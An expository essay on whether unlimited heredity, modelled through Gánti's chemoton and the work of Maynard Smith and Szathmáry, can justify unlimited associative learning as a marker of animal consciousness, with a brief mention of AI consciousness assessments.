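# Unlimited heredity as the model for a marker of consciousness

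## The question and its terms

Unlimited heredity is the capacity of living things to pass on so many possible kinds of variation that no population could ever exhaust them. In organisms on Earth, DNA provides this capacity. Origin-of-life researchers disagree about what life is, but some treat unlimited heredity as proof that life is present because, they argue, it could not have arisen in a world without living systems. Agreeing on this marker gives them something to look for, date and model while they still disagree about the nature of life.

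Simona Ginsburg of the Open University of Israel, Eva Jablonka of Tel Aviv University and Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics want to study consciousness in the same way. Theories of consciousness also conflict, and the three propose that a single capacity can show that the change from unconscious to conscious animals is complete. They nominate unlimited associative learning (UAL), which is so open-ended that no animal could form all the associations open to it in its lifetime. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call it the within-lifetime analogue of unlimited heredity, and they trace their method to the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti and the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They conjecture that UAL is found in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit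 flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. How much the model supports the proposal depends on whether unlimited heredity shows that life is present, and whether a method that works for life would also work for consciousness.

The question now matters for AI systems that learn flexibly. If open-ended learning shows that an animal is conscious, people will ask whether it shows the same of a machine. In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka already ask this. Learning also figures in current assessments of AI consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) lists the ability to reverse a learned association among its indicators. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) makes continual learning a condition of consciousness and argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not meet it.

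### Heredity, copying and metabolism

Heredity is the tendency of a copy or an offspring to resemble what it came from, including its variations. Kittens resemble cats in general, and a cat born with an extra toe also tends to have kittens with extra toes. Natural selection can act on such variations because they are inherited.

Things can multiply without heredity. In *The evolution of replicators*, Szathmáry repeats Maynard Smith's example of fire. A fire spreads and starts new fires, but the colour, shape and temperature of each depend on its surroundings, not on whether a match or a burner lit it, so a curtain lit by a blue gas flame does not burn blue.

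Nor does every increase in number count as multiplication. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, consider a glass of water that someone divides in two. There are now two portions, each much like the original except in volume, but a litre of water divided does not give two litres. On their account a thing multiplies only if the process takes in new material, if more of the thing comes out than went in, and if the offspring can do what the parent did. Szathmáry writes the scheme as a chemical reaction:

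A + X → 2A + Y

Here A is the thing that multiplies, X the raw material and Y the waste. A bacterium in sugar solution fits this scheme. It takes in sugar, gives off waste and becomes two bacteria, each of which can divide again. If only one A came out, the process would maintain A without multiplying it. Chemists call a reaction autocatalytic when it makes more of the substance that drives it.

Parent and offspring need not be identical for this. Zachar and Szathmáry count two things as equivalent when selection in their environment cannot distinguish them better than chance. For example, the genetic triplets UCA and AGU differ in every letter but code for the same amino acid, so selection that acts only on the resulting protein cannot distinguish them.

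A replicator is anything whose own structure influences the structure of its copies. A sheet of paper in a photocopier qualifies, even though the machine does the copying, because a smudge on the sheet appears on the copy and on copies of that copy. Richard Dawkins introduced the term in 1976 for genes and for memes, his name for units of culture such as songs and ideas. Biologists have disagreed about its limits ever since. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* sets out one common usage, in which a replicator is any entity that can make copies of itself. Zachar and Szathmáry require that the copies be able to start new rounds of copying. The Queen's head on British postage stamps does not meet this requirement, because printers reproduce the silhouette many times but no printed head gives rise to another.

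Genes replicate by template copying, in which the original serves as a pattern for assembling the copy unit by unit. DNA has four kinds of unit, and each pairs with one particular partner. Loose units line up opposite their partners along a single strand and join into a second strand, which is complementary to the first as a photographic negative is to a print. The two strands then separate, and each can serve as a template. Short strands separate unaided, but long ones hold together, and in a cell enzymes have to unwind them. Szathmáry points out that it makes sense to call a bacterium's chromosome half copied when half of it exists in duplicate.

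The same machinery copies nearly any sequence equally well, so it copies mistakes as faithfully as everything else. With long strands, the number of possible sequences vastly exceeds the number of individuals the Earth could support. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry call heredity unlimited when possible types outnumber individuals in this way.

Metabolism is the chemistry by which a living thing takes in matter and energy, builds and maintains itself, and gets rid of waste. Someone who eats a slice of bread turns part of it into warmth and movement and part into new tissue, and breathes out some of the remains as carbon dioxide. Metabolism and heredity can each occur without the other. A mule has a metabolism but is almost always sterile, while the sheet in the photocopier passes on its smudges without any metabolism. In cells the two depend on each other, since metabolism supplies the units that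 template copying assembles into new strands, and genes affect metabolism.

### Phenomenal consciousness

Philosophers say that a being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. The phrase helps some readers but not others. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel doubts that the notion can be defined by its parts, as a rectangle can, or by its causal role, as a heart can be defined by the pumping of blood, because theorists disagree about what those parts or that role would be. He defines it by example instead, as one might explain "furniture" by pointing to tables and chairs and ruling out sinks.

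Schwitzgebel's positive examples include a headache, the taste of a drink, a tune running through one's head, sudden fear on the road after a near-accident, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails and the absorption of fats in the intestine, but some are mental. A person who would answer "twenty-four" to "six times four" does not experience that disposition before being asked. People also do not see a picture that flashes up for a few milliseconds before another display masks it, even if it affects what they do later. Phenomenal consciousness is the obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. He deliberately leaves hard cases open in his definition, such as whether a snail feels anything when a finger touches its eyestalk.

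The debate about animals concerns the simplest form of consciousness, called minimal consciousness or sentience. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, use "consciousness" and "sentience" as synonyms, and their examples are seeing red, smelling jasmine, and feeling pain or hunger. Consciousness in their sense does not require language, or the ability to relive the past and imagine the future, which they think evolved later. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, also separate experiencing red from being aware that one is experiencing it. An animal could be in pain in this sense without thinking that it is in pain.

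### Associative learning

Associative learning consists in forming a link between one event and another, or between an action and its result. A child who has burnt a hand on a stove keeps away from stoves. The standard laboratory case comes from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes an operation that moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek or chin, where an experimenter could measure the saliva. When food entered the dog's mouth, saliva flowed within one or two seconds. But the beat of a metronome, which the dog had come to treat as a signal for food, also worked. Saliva appeared after nine seconds, the experimenters counted eleven drops in the course of 45 seconds, and the dog licked its lips and turned towards the place where its food usually arrived. (Popular accounts give Pavlov a bell. According to the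 encyclopedia entry *Pavlov, Ivan*, he may never have used one.)

Food in the mouth is the unconditioned stimulus because it produces saliva without any learning. The metronome is the conditioned stimulus because its effect depends on the dog's experience. Salivation is the unconditioned response when the food causes it and the conditioned response when the metronome does. The sight of food is also a conditioned stimulus. Pavlov reports that a Dr Zitovich raised puppies on nothing but milk and then showed them bread and meat, and they did not salivate. They began to salivate at the sight of these foods only after eating them several times. Pavlov compared the inborn reflex to a private telephone line that is always connected, and the conditioned reflex to a call through an exchange, where someone must first make the connection.

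In Pavlov's procedure the animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. An animal can also learn the consequences of its own behaviour, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Psychologists call this operant or instrumental conditioning. Bronfman and colleagues explain that both kinds of learning depend on surprise. If the metronome already predicts the food perfectly and an experimenter adds a light, the food is no surprise and the dog learns little or nothing about the light.

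Pavlov explained all this without mentioning the dog's feelings, and he chose to measure saliva partly because observers were less tempted to interpret it in human terms. Ginsburg, Jablonka and Birch do not treat every case of associative learning as a sign of consciousness. Bronfman and colleagues exclude the sea slug *Aplysia* and the nematode worm *C. elegans* because the associations these animals form are too restricted to count as unlimited associative learning (UAL).

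### Definition, criterion and marker

A marker of life or consciousness is a feature whose presence shows that a system is alive or conscious, but whose absence leaves the question open. A criterion would sort every case into yes or no, and a definition would state what life or consciousness is.

Suppose a farmer wants to know whether an animal crossed a field in the night. A definition of "animal" would not answer the question. A camera that fired whenever an animal crossed, and never otherwise, would give the farmer a criterion. A footprint in the mud is a marker. It shows that an animal passed, though nobody could work out from it what an animal is. A missing footprint doesn't show that no animal passed, since the ground may have been too hard to take one.

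A footprint is good evidence of an animal only because people know that prints of that shape need feet to make them. Birch and colleagues look for a similar connection. They list capacities, called hallmarks, that researchers with opposed theories can agree are jointly enough for life or for consciousness, and then ask whether any single capacity requires all of them. They call such a capacity a transition marker, and evidence of it is evidence that the evolutionary transition is complete. A footprint under snow that fell at midnight shows that the animal was there by midnight, perhaps hours earlier. A transition marker likewise gives only the latest date by which the transition was complete.

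The argument then depends on the hallmarks being jointly sufficient for consciousness. On this view, a system that has all of them is conscious, but one that lacks some may be conscious too. In 2016, however, Bronfman and colleagues had described the hallmarks as individually necessary as well as jointly sufficient, which would make the list itself a criterion. By 2020 Birch and colleagues claimed only sufficiency, and only for living organisms under the actual laws of nature.

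The absence of a marker does not prove the absence of consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg regard human babies as conscious from birth, although the behaviour that reveals UAL appears only later, once the child has stored enough memories. Similarly, a slug that failed every test for UAL might still be conscious.

### Four views of life

Whether unlimited heredity is a marker of life or part of its definition depends partly on what one takes life to be. Gánti saw life as a form of chemical organisation, which he described in a model called the chemoton. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry put open-ended heredity at the centre, and state in *From Replicators to Reproducers* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith 1997) that life depends on replicators that can exist in an indefinitely large number of forms. Sceptics about defining life hold that nobody can give a satisfactory definition, at least for now, or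 that biology can do without one. Defenders of strong artificial life claim that some computer processes are alive and do not merely simulate life.

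## Gánti's view of life as a chemical organisation

Tibor Gánti (1933–2009) studied chemical engineering and ran a yeast laboratory in Budapest before he turned to theoretical biology. According to National Geographic, he concluded in his 1966 textbook of molecular biology that science did not understand how life was organised. He gave his own answer in 1971 in *The Principles of Life*, a book in Hungarian that contained an early, incomplete version of a model cell he called the chemoton, short for "chemical automaton".

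The chemoton has three parts: a cycle of reactions that serves as its metabolism, a polymer (a chain of small units called monomers) that serves as a template for copies of itself, and a membrane around both. Gánti regarded none of the three as alive by itself. On his view, a system is alive when its chemistry links these parts so closely that none can keep growing without the others, whichever molecules they are made of. *A Theory of Biochemical Supersystems* (Gánti, 1979) presents the chemoton as the simplest living system theoretically possible. It has no genetic code and no enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in real cells.

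### The reactions

The table gives the chemoton's reactions in simplified form. Several of them can also run backwards.

| Part | Reaction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | A₁ + X → A₂ | A cycle molecule takes in nutrient |
| Metabolism | A₂ → A₃ + Y | It gives off waste |
| Metabolism | A₃ → A₄ + V | It gives off a monomer for the template |
| Metabolism | A₄ → A₅ + T′ | It gives off an unfinished membrane molecule |
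| Metabolism | A₅ → 2A₁ | It splits into two of the molecules that began the cycle |
| Template | pV + nV → 2pV + nR | A template pV takes up n monomers, becomes two templates and releases n molecules of a by-product, R |
| Membrane | T′ + R → T | The by-product completes the membrane molecule, which then joins the membrane |

One full turn of the cycle adds up to this:

A₁ + X → 2A₁ + Y + V + T′

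X stands for however much nutrient one turn of the cycle requires. Zachar (2011), in *Replicator Formalism*, credits Gánti with the clearest statement that every molecule in such a cycle doubles with each turn. Some real cycles, such as the formose reaction, do this without enzymes. In that reaction, a sugar with two carbon atoms picks up two molecules of formaldehyde, which have one carbon atom each. The resulting four-carbon sugar then splits into two molecules of the original sugar.

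The by-product R connects the template to the membrane. Metabolism makes unfinished membrane molecules that need R to be complete, and only template copying supplies R. If copying stops, the unfinished molecules pile up and the membrane stops growing. If metabolism stops, there are no monomers for copying. Without a membrane, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would slow down. The three parts keep pace without a central controller because each uses what another makes, in fixed proportions.

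Gánti has the chemoton divide when its surface has doubled, for geometric reasons. When everything in the cell has doubled, it has twice its original volume and twice its original membrane. A single sphere of twice the volume would need only about 1.6 times the original surface (2 to the power of two thirds), so the cell has too much membrane for one sphere. Two spheres of the original size have exactly the doubled volume and surface.

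### A worked example

Suppose a newborn chemoton has 100 cycle molecules, one template and a membrane of 100 molecules, and that each cycle molecule goes round the cycle once. The cell now has 200 cycle molecules, 100 free monomers and 100 unfinished membrane molecules. If the template needs 100 monomers, the cell can copy it exactly once. Copying releases 100 molecules of R, which complete the unfinished membrane molecules, so the membrane grows to 200 molecules. Everything the cell started with has doubled, and after an even division each daughter has what its mother started with.

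*Two Different Template Replicators Coexisting in the Same Protocell* (Zachar, Fedor and Szathmáry, 2011) uses the same count. The template is a double strand, and n is the number of monomers in both strands together, so a template of 100 monomers has two strands of 50. It takes up another 100 monomers one at a time, releasing one R for each, and then separates into two double strands of the original length.

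If the template is only 80 monomers long and everything else stays the same, one turn of the cycle still yields 100 monomers and 100 unfinished membrane molecules. But one copy of the template uses only 80 monomers and releases only 80 molecules of R, so the membrane reaches 180 molecules and the cell isn't ready to divide. Twenty monomers and twenty unfinished membrane molecules are left over.

Chemoton models usually let copying start only once free monomers reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 monomers and the cell copies one template at a time. It has 20 monomers and needs 60 more, so 60 of its 200 cycle molecules have to go round the cycle again. Copying then resumes, its first 20 steps release the missing 20 molecules of R, and the cell divides. The shorter template has therefore delayed division, and by then the cell has 260 cycle molecules instead of 200, with one template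 a quarter of the way through its next copy. Each daughter starts with about 130 cycle molecules and 30 spare monomers, so its timing will be different again.

Zachar and colleagues leave out the threshold, so the shorter template causes no delay. The 20 spare monomers go straight into the next copy, adding them releases the missing R, and the membrane is complete on time. The shorter length instead changes the number of templates. The cell takes up 100 monomers between divisions whatever the length of its templates, so after many generations newborn cells have an average of 1.25 templates of 80 monomers.

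In both cases the daughters inherit the new length because they copy the templates they receive. A chain of identical units codes for nothing, but under the threshold rule its length affects how fast the system containing it multiplies, so selection could act on its length.

### What the simulations found

Several groups have simulated the chemoton. Most solved equations for the average rate of each reaction, and their simulated cells grew and divided in a stable rhythm under various conditions. But in a model by Munteanu and Solé, small changes in concentration could drastically alter the time between divisions. Zachar and colleagues, who review these results, could not explain why the models differ.

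Average rates can mislead when a cell has only a few molecules of each kind. Zachar and colleagues therefore simulated the reactions one at a time, choosing each at random, with faster reactions more likely. They started one cell with 200 cycle molecules, 20 templates of six monomers each and a membrane of only ten molecules, and had it divide when the membrane passed 200 molecules. Despite these odd starting amounts, each component settled at its own typical level, and the cell then grew and divided regularly. Lengthening the metabolic cycle from five molecules to twelve made almost no difference.

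Their second model concerns a problem about early heredity called Eigen's paradox, after the chemist Manfred Eigen. Without enzymes to make copying accurate, errors would ruin a long template within a few generations, but a short template has no room for the instructions to make such enzymes. Several short templates might carry enough information between them, but the fastest to copy would crowd out the others unless something prevented it. If two templates start in equal numbers, and one doubles every hour and the other every two hours, the first doubles 24 times in a day and the second 12 times, leaving 4,096 copies of the fast one for each copy of the slow one.

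Zachar and colleagues gave their protocell two kinds of monomer, V and W, both made from one precursor. Each kind formed its own template. In separate runs, the W template grew as fast as the V template, ten times as fast, or a hundred times as fast. Both templates survived every time, even when nutrient arrived slowly. The fast template could not grow unchecked because metabolism supplies monomers only as fast as the whole cell grows. Unused monomers can also turn back into the precursor, and each division halves the stock of both templates.

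This suggests that Eigen's paradox restricts early life less than people had thought, but the program assumes a lot. The code triggers division when the membrane reaches a set size, so the simulation doesn't test whether a real membrane would split at that size. Zachar and colleagues also don't model how templates are copied, and they acknowledge that copying DNA or RNA without enzymes was in general an unsolved problem. Each template is a chain of identical monomers, so even when two kinds coexist, the cell inherits little more than their lengths and the number of each.

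### Gánti's criteria of life

Gánti designed the chemoton to meet a list of criteria that he had drawn up beforehand. The philosopher Bedau, in *What is Life?*, and Korthof (2003), in *The Principles of Life*, a review named after Gánti's book, both go through the list. Five criteria are "real" or "absolute". Gánti holds that an individual is alive if it meets all five and is not alive if it fails any of them:

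1. It is a unit, and its separated parts do not have the properties of the whole.
2. It has a metabolism.
3. It is inherently stable, which means that it stays the same system while its surroundings change, as a mammal keeps its temperature in the cold.
4. It has a subsystem that carries information useful to the whole. A cookery book carries information too, but none about how to make a cookery book.
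5. It regulates its own processes.

According to Korthof, the chemoton meets all five of Gánti's criteria for life. It is a unit because removing any of its parts would leave only ordinary chemistry. The cycle is its metabolism, and the template carries its information. Its reactions depend on one another, which keeps it stable and regulated.

Three further criteria are "potential": growth and reproduction, the capacity for hereditary change and evolution, and mortality. An individual need not meet them to be alive. A sterile mule is alive, for example, and so is an old dog that can no longer have puppies. But life could not populate a planet unless enough individuals met them.

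Gánti treats hereditary change as a potential criterion of life. He separates it from heredity, which he includes under reproduction, and from the possession of information, which is an absolute criterion. On his view, a cell that always copied its DNA perfectly would be alive, though its descendants would never evolve. He describes evolution as "the property of producing increasingly complex and differentiated forms" over very many generations. Szathmáry, who edited the English edition with the philosopher James Griesemer, comments that only populations evolve. Bedau therefore rewords the criterion to require only that a living thing be able to belong to a population that can evolve.

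A diagram in the English edition shows units of life and units of evolution as two overlapping sets. Viruses evolve, but they are outside the set of living things because they have no metabolism of their own. On Gánti's view, then, the capacity to evolve isn't enough to show that something is alive.

A later paper, *‘Whole Organism’, Systems Biology, and Top-Down Criteria for Evaluating Scenarios*, lists four properties that would make us judge something to be alive: clear limits in space, dependence on a steady flow of energy and materials, a complex interior, and the gradual replacement of most of its parts. None of these requires reproduction, and the paper argues that things were alive in this sense before anything could evolve by natural selection.

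Jablonka and Ginsburg describe Gánti's list as a compilation of features that most biologists, chemists, geologists and philosophers consider jointly sufficient for a minimal living system that persists in evolution. But in a passage reprinted in *The principles of life (selections)* (Bedau and Cleland, 2010), Gánti calls it "a quite new system of life criteria" that differs entirely from the classical list of life phenomena, and complains that biology had failed for two thousand years to find such criteria. A new list can win agreement later, but researchers who want to copy his method for consciousness need hallmarks that rival theorists already accept, and Gánti does not seem to have started from any such agreement.

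Bedau raises the more general difficulty that anyone who lists the hallmarks of life must already have some idea of what counts as alive, or they could not decide what to include. The list is based on that idea and so can't prove it. For instance, Gánti excludes viruses by requiring metabolism, and someone who thinks viruses are alive will reject that requirement.

Whether life needs exactly the chemoton's three parts is also unsettled. Ametaj (2026), in *The Triadic Principle of Biology*, proposes that stable, self-maintaining biological systems require information, the transformation of energy and material, and a boundary. These three functions correspond closely to the chemoton's template, metabolism and membrane. Ametaj presents this as an untested hypothesis and compares it with rival schemes, including a two-function scheme that combines information and boundary into self-preservation.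 He suggests deciding between the schemes by deliberately disturbing a system and seeing which scheme best predicts how it recovers.

### Did Gánti make unlimited heredity the marker of life?

Ginsburg and Jablonka (2015), in *The teleological transitions in evolution*, present the marker as part of Gánti's own strategy. They say he listed the characteristics of living systems capable of open-ended evolution, built a model with those characteristics, and identified one capacity, unlimited heredity, that can mark the transition to life. Bronfman and colleagues also say that he suggested unlimited heredity as the marker, and that later work "sharpened and developed" the suggestion. In 2025, Jablonka and Ginsburg again say that he identified unlimited heredity as the marker.

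His criteria make this doubtful. Bedau and Korthof both go through them, and neither describes any one criterion as a sign that the others are met. Hereditary change is among the potential criteria, which are requirements for a living world, not tests of whether an individual is alive. The criterion does not specify how many hereditary types must be possible. The basic chemoton, which Gánti considered alive, can pass on only differences in the length and number of its templates. Zachar and colleagues describe this as "at least limited heredity".

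Gánti's potential criterion of evolution arguably requires unlimited heredity, even if he did not draw that conclusion, because producing ever more complex forms over a very long series of generations would soon exhaust a small stock of hereditary types. Bronfman and colleagues may have this in mind when they write that unlimited heredity marks the transition to "sustainable" life. If a planet's organisms could not adapt, they might well all die out. But then unlimited heredity would show that life can last, which Gánti's absolute criteria do not require.

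Most likely, Gánti supplied the model and the criteria, and later authors turned unlimited heredity into a marker. His work took a long time to reach them. National Geographic dates the chemoton's first appearance in English to 1987, in a rough translation that few people noticed, although his *A Theory of Biochemical Supersystems* had come out in English in 1979. The model became better known after Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, whose own account of life centres on unlimited heredity, gave it a prominent place in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

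Jablonka and Ginsburg credit Gánti with a list of eight capacities: a boundary, metabolism, stability, information storage, regulation, growth, reproduction and death. Gánti's own earlier list also has eight criteria, but it counts growth and reproduction as one and includes hereditary change, which their list omits. The omission helps the argument, because unlimited heredity would otherwise partly repeat one of the capacities it is supposed to reveal. Since the marker is now separate from the list, one can ask whether it requires everything on it.

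None of this refutes the proposal about consciousness, since a method can be sound whoever invented it. But Gánti's authority does not support the step from unlimited heredity to life, so those who take that step need their own argument for it.

The philosopher Irvine (2021) points out in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* that only some versions of the chemoton have unlimited heredity. If a template contains two kinds of monomer in any order, a strand of 50 has 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about a million billion, and each additional monomer doubles the number. A template with one kind of monomer has only one possible sequence at each length. Irvine thinks the different versions suggest an evolutionary path from non-living systems to minimal living systems with limited heredity, and then to full living systems with unlimited heredity.

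If that path is right, unlimited heredity appears only after life has begun. It could still be a marker in Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka's sense, but it would be little help in working out when life started. Simpler chemotons might have been dividing for millions of years before the first long, variable templates appeared.

### Autopoiesis and autonomy

Other researchers besides Gánti looked for life in the organisation of chemical reactions. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* lists five formal models of minimal life that researchers in different countries developed independently. Most of these models have no template like the chemoton's. One of them, autopoiesis, which means "self-production", was proposed by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela.

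Stano (2018), in *Is Research on “Synthetic Cells” Moving to the Next Level?*, summarises autopoiesis in three points. An autopoietic system makes its own boundary, which separates it from its surroundings. A network of processes inside it continually produces and destroys its components, including those of the boundary, using energy and materials from outside. The system continues to do this when its surroundings disturb it. A candle flame also keeps its shape while its matter changes, but it does not make its own boundary.

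Like an autopoietic system, the chemoton makes its own membrane and contents. The main difference is that the chemoton also has a template, a separate part that stores information. Autopoiesis requires neither a template nor reproduction. In the 1990s chemists made simple systems based on autopoiesis from fatty acids, which form small closed bubbles in water. They added a compound that breaks down into more fatty acid, so that the bubbles grew and multiplied by making their own boundary material. These bubbles have something like a metabolism and a membrane, but no template.

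Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, Juli Peretó and Alvaro Moreno accept the emphasis on self-production but also require the capacity to evolve, which Gánti did not require of individual living things. They define a living being as an autonomous system capable of open-ended evolution. By "autonomous" they mean that the system builds and maintains itself by controlling the flow of energy and matter through it. By "open-ended" they mean that its descendants can vary with no fixed upper limit on their complexity.

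The three accounts disagree about simple protocells. A protocell that maintains itself and its membrane but has no template is autopoietic, and many who accept autopoiesis would call it alive. Gánti would not, because it lacks a subsystem that carries information. If it also had a template with one kind of monomer, Gánti would call it alive, but Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno would not, because it could pass on so little. All three accounts can count a protocell as alive if its templates can have any of a vast number of sequences and those sequences affect what the cell does.

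A marker is attractive because people who disagree about the first two protocells can still agree about the third. But the third also has a metabolism and a membrane, and the same people may not agree about a long template on its own. On Gánti's account, for example, a virus is not alive, even though it can have a long and variable genome.

### Attempts to build one

One objection to the chemoton is that it exists only on paper and in computers. Korthof reports that Szathmáry thinks a chemoton without enzymes, as Gánti described it, may be unfeasible or even impossible, because enzymes speed up reactions a million times or more. But Szathmáry also holds that this would not invalidate the chemoton as a model of the system that enzymes regulate. Enzymes can only speed up reactions that already occur, and the chemoton describes those reactions. This defends the chemoton as an account of what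 life is, but it is harder to defend as an account of how life began, since the first cells would have had to work without enzymes.

Korthof mentions a cell-like system from 2012 that had a membrane, powered itself and kept its internal state steady. He judges that it seems to meet four of Gánti's five absolute criteria and lacks only a genetic subsystem, so it was something like a chemoton without a template. In 2008 another team assembled the complete 582,970-unit genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which is a very long template, but with no cell around it. Neither project shows that a chemoton's three parts can be made to depend on one another as Gánti's reactions require.

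Most work on synthetic cells starts with molecules taken from living cells. As Stano recounts, Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zürich began enclosing biological molecules in liposomes, small bubbles with a fatty membrane like a cell's, in the 1990s. Between 1999 and 2004 several groups got liposomes to make proteins from genes. Many experimenters have since used a commercial kit, introduced in 2001, that contains only a known set of parts from the bacterium *E. coli*.

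A bubble of this kind makes proteins for a while and then stops, because it uses up its supplies and its waste accumulates. To keep going, it would have to produce all its own components. These include the enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) that it uses to make proteins, so it would have to make new ones with those it already has. Stano compared the synthetic cells of 2018 to miniature bioreactors, and considered them closer to machines than to organisms, because they performed tasks their builders had chosen and could not sustain themselves. The field was already changing rapidly when he wrote, so we can't judge its state in 2026 from his survey.

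A working chemoton would show that its three parts can keep one another going, which the simulations assume. If it had only one kind of monomer, it would also be a real example for the disagreement about limited heredity. Gánti's followers would say that its makers had created life, while those who require open-ended evolution would say that they had not yet done so.

DNA can have any sequence, but a synthetic cell that contains DNA has no heredity unless it copies the DNA and passes it on. Even if it did, a synthetic cell that relied on ribosomes and enzymes from *E. coli* would be using parts made by living cells, so it could not show that unlimited heredity arises without life.

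## Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's view of life as open-ended heredity

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry asked what natural selection needs in order to produce something as complicated as a cell, whereas Gánti asked how a single cell's chemistry keeps it going. They answered that it needs a kind of heredity with so many possible types that evolution can always produce new ones.

### What natural selection needs

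Natural selection works on things that multiply, vary and pass on their variations. Suppose someone adds an antibiotic to a dish of bacteria, and a few of the bacteria can resist it. If bacteria did not multiply, the resistant ones would survive but never spread. If they were all alike, all would live or all would die. If offspring did not inherit resistance, the next generation would be as vulnerable as the original population. Maynard Smith called anything that meets all three conditions a unit of evolution.

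A unit of evolution may still have little capacity to evolve. If a replicator can exist in only four forms, selection can make the best of them common but can produce no further improvement until conditions change. Bronfman and colleagues therefore argue that traits can last and accumulate only if the possible hereditary variants far outnumber the challenges a lineage is likely to face.

Only continuing adaptation requires unlimited heredity. A few heritable types allow a little evolution, and Zachar and Szathmáry point out that selection can act even on replicators that never vary. If two fixed types compete, the one that multiplies faster will probably eliminate the other. A reviewer's comment published with *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system* therefore goes too far in claiming that only unlimited heredity makes Darwinian evolution possible.

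Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995), in *Language and life*, apply this reasoning to organisms elsewhere in the galaxy. They are confident that such organisms would have heredity, and they guess at the "language" that would carry it. It would be digital, made up of distinct symbols. The words "two eggs" in a recipe can be copied from cook to cook a hundred times without changing. But if the recipe shows the thickness of the pastry as a line, each cook will draw the line slightly too long or too short, and after a hundred copies the pastry could be any thickness. The language would also need an indefinitely large number of possible messages and accurate copying, and the messages would have to affect their own chances of survival and replication. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry find two such languages on Earth, the nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and human language.

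### Copying as a whole and copying unit by unit

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry classify replicators by how many types they can have and by how they copy, both in their 1995 book and the 1997 paper *From Replicators to Reproducers*.

In the formose cycle, a sugar doubles without enzymes. It is copied as a whole, so it is never half duplicated the way a bacterial chromosome can be. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith called such copying "processive", and later "holistic".

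The cycle has almost no heredity. According to the 1995 book, replication requires that an A give rise to two As and that, if a B replaces the A, the same process yield two Bs. A chemical cycle could pass this test only if it had alternative versions that each reproduced themselves, and in 2000 Szathmáry knew of only hypothetical examples. At most, a cell could inherit the presence or absence of the whole cycle, which is a single bit of information.

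Short templates replicate unit by unit, which Szathmáry and Maynard Smith call modular replication. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made the first artificial template of this kind in 1986. He chose a sequence that is its own complement, so each new strand is identical to the template. Because no enzyme pulls the strands apart, they have to be short, which limits their heredity. A strand of six units, each one of four kinds, has 4⁶ (4,096) possible sequences, and even a tiny drop of solution can hold far more molecules than there are sequences.

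DNA also copies unit by unit, but enzymes unwind it, so a strand can be millions of units long. This length makes its heredity unlimited.

Zachar and Szathmáry place the boundary between limited and unlimited heredity at the point where the number of possible types equals the population size. In a population of a trillion molecules, a strand built from four kinds of unit reaches the boundary at a length of 20, since 4²⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Taken literally, this rule means that a replicator with 16 possible types would have unlimited heredity in a population of ten but lose it when the population grew to twenty. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, sets a stricter standard, requiring the possible types to vastly exceed the number of individuals even over the whole history of life. This suits a marker better, because a system should not stop showing signs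 of life when its population grows.

Most of the variety among long strands comes from the order of their units. Szathmáry compares them with a hypothetical bubble of fatty molecules that helps to make more molecules like those it already contains. Its offspring could inherit the proportions of its molecules but not a sequence. A hundred molecules of four kinds can form at most 176,851 different mixtures, and fewer if some mixtures fail to reproduce themselves, whereas a strand of a hundred units of four kinds can have any of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences.

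### Replicators and reproducers

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith classify organisms as reproducers that contain replicators. Organisms are not replicators themselves, because nothing copies them. If a chemist cuts ten units off a template, its copies are ten units short. But if a breeder docks a dog's tail, its puppies still have full tails, because they develop from fertilised eggs and are not copied from the adult's body. The dog's cells do copy its DNA, so the dog contains replicators. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith took the concept of a reproducer from James Griesemer and use it to emphasise the role of development in evolution.

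Unlimited heredity is a property of replicators, but the things people ordinarily call alive, such as dogs and bacteria, are reproducers. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith claim that life depends on replicators with unlimited heredity, which makes such heredity necessary for life. A marker of life requires the converse, that wherever there is unlimited heredity there is life. Someone could accept their claim and still deny the converse, because replicators with unlimited heredity might exist without being part of anything alive.

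### How many sequences there are

In *Bit by Bit*, Joyce (2012) imagines a pond in which RNA strands form at random. To contain one copy of each of the roughly 10²⁴ possible strands of 40 units, the pond would need 27 kilograms of RNA, which he considers highly implausible.

Each added unit multiplies the number of possible sequences by four, so a strand of 100 units has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. That is 4⁶⁰ times as many as a strand of 40 units has, and each molecule weighs two and a half times as much. A collection containing one molecule of every 100-unit sequence would weigh about 9 × 10³⁷ kilograms, roughly 10¹³ times as much as the Earth. A typical bacterial gene is about 1,000 units long.

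No population could produce more than a minute fraction of these sequences, but natural selection can proceed through small changes to a sequence that already works. A strand of 100 units has only 300 neighbours that differ from it in one unit, because each unit can change to any of three others. A fairly small population can produce all 300, and selection can keep the best. That sequence then has 300 neighbours of its own, most of them new.

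Evolution first needs a strand that can copy itself. Joyce suggests that if millions of the possible 40-unit RNA sequences could copy themselves, a milligram of random RNA might by chance contain one. The strand would also have to make copies faster than they broke down, and accurately enough for the good copies not to disappear among the bad ones.

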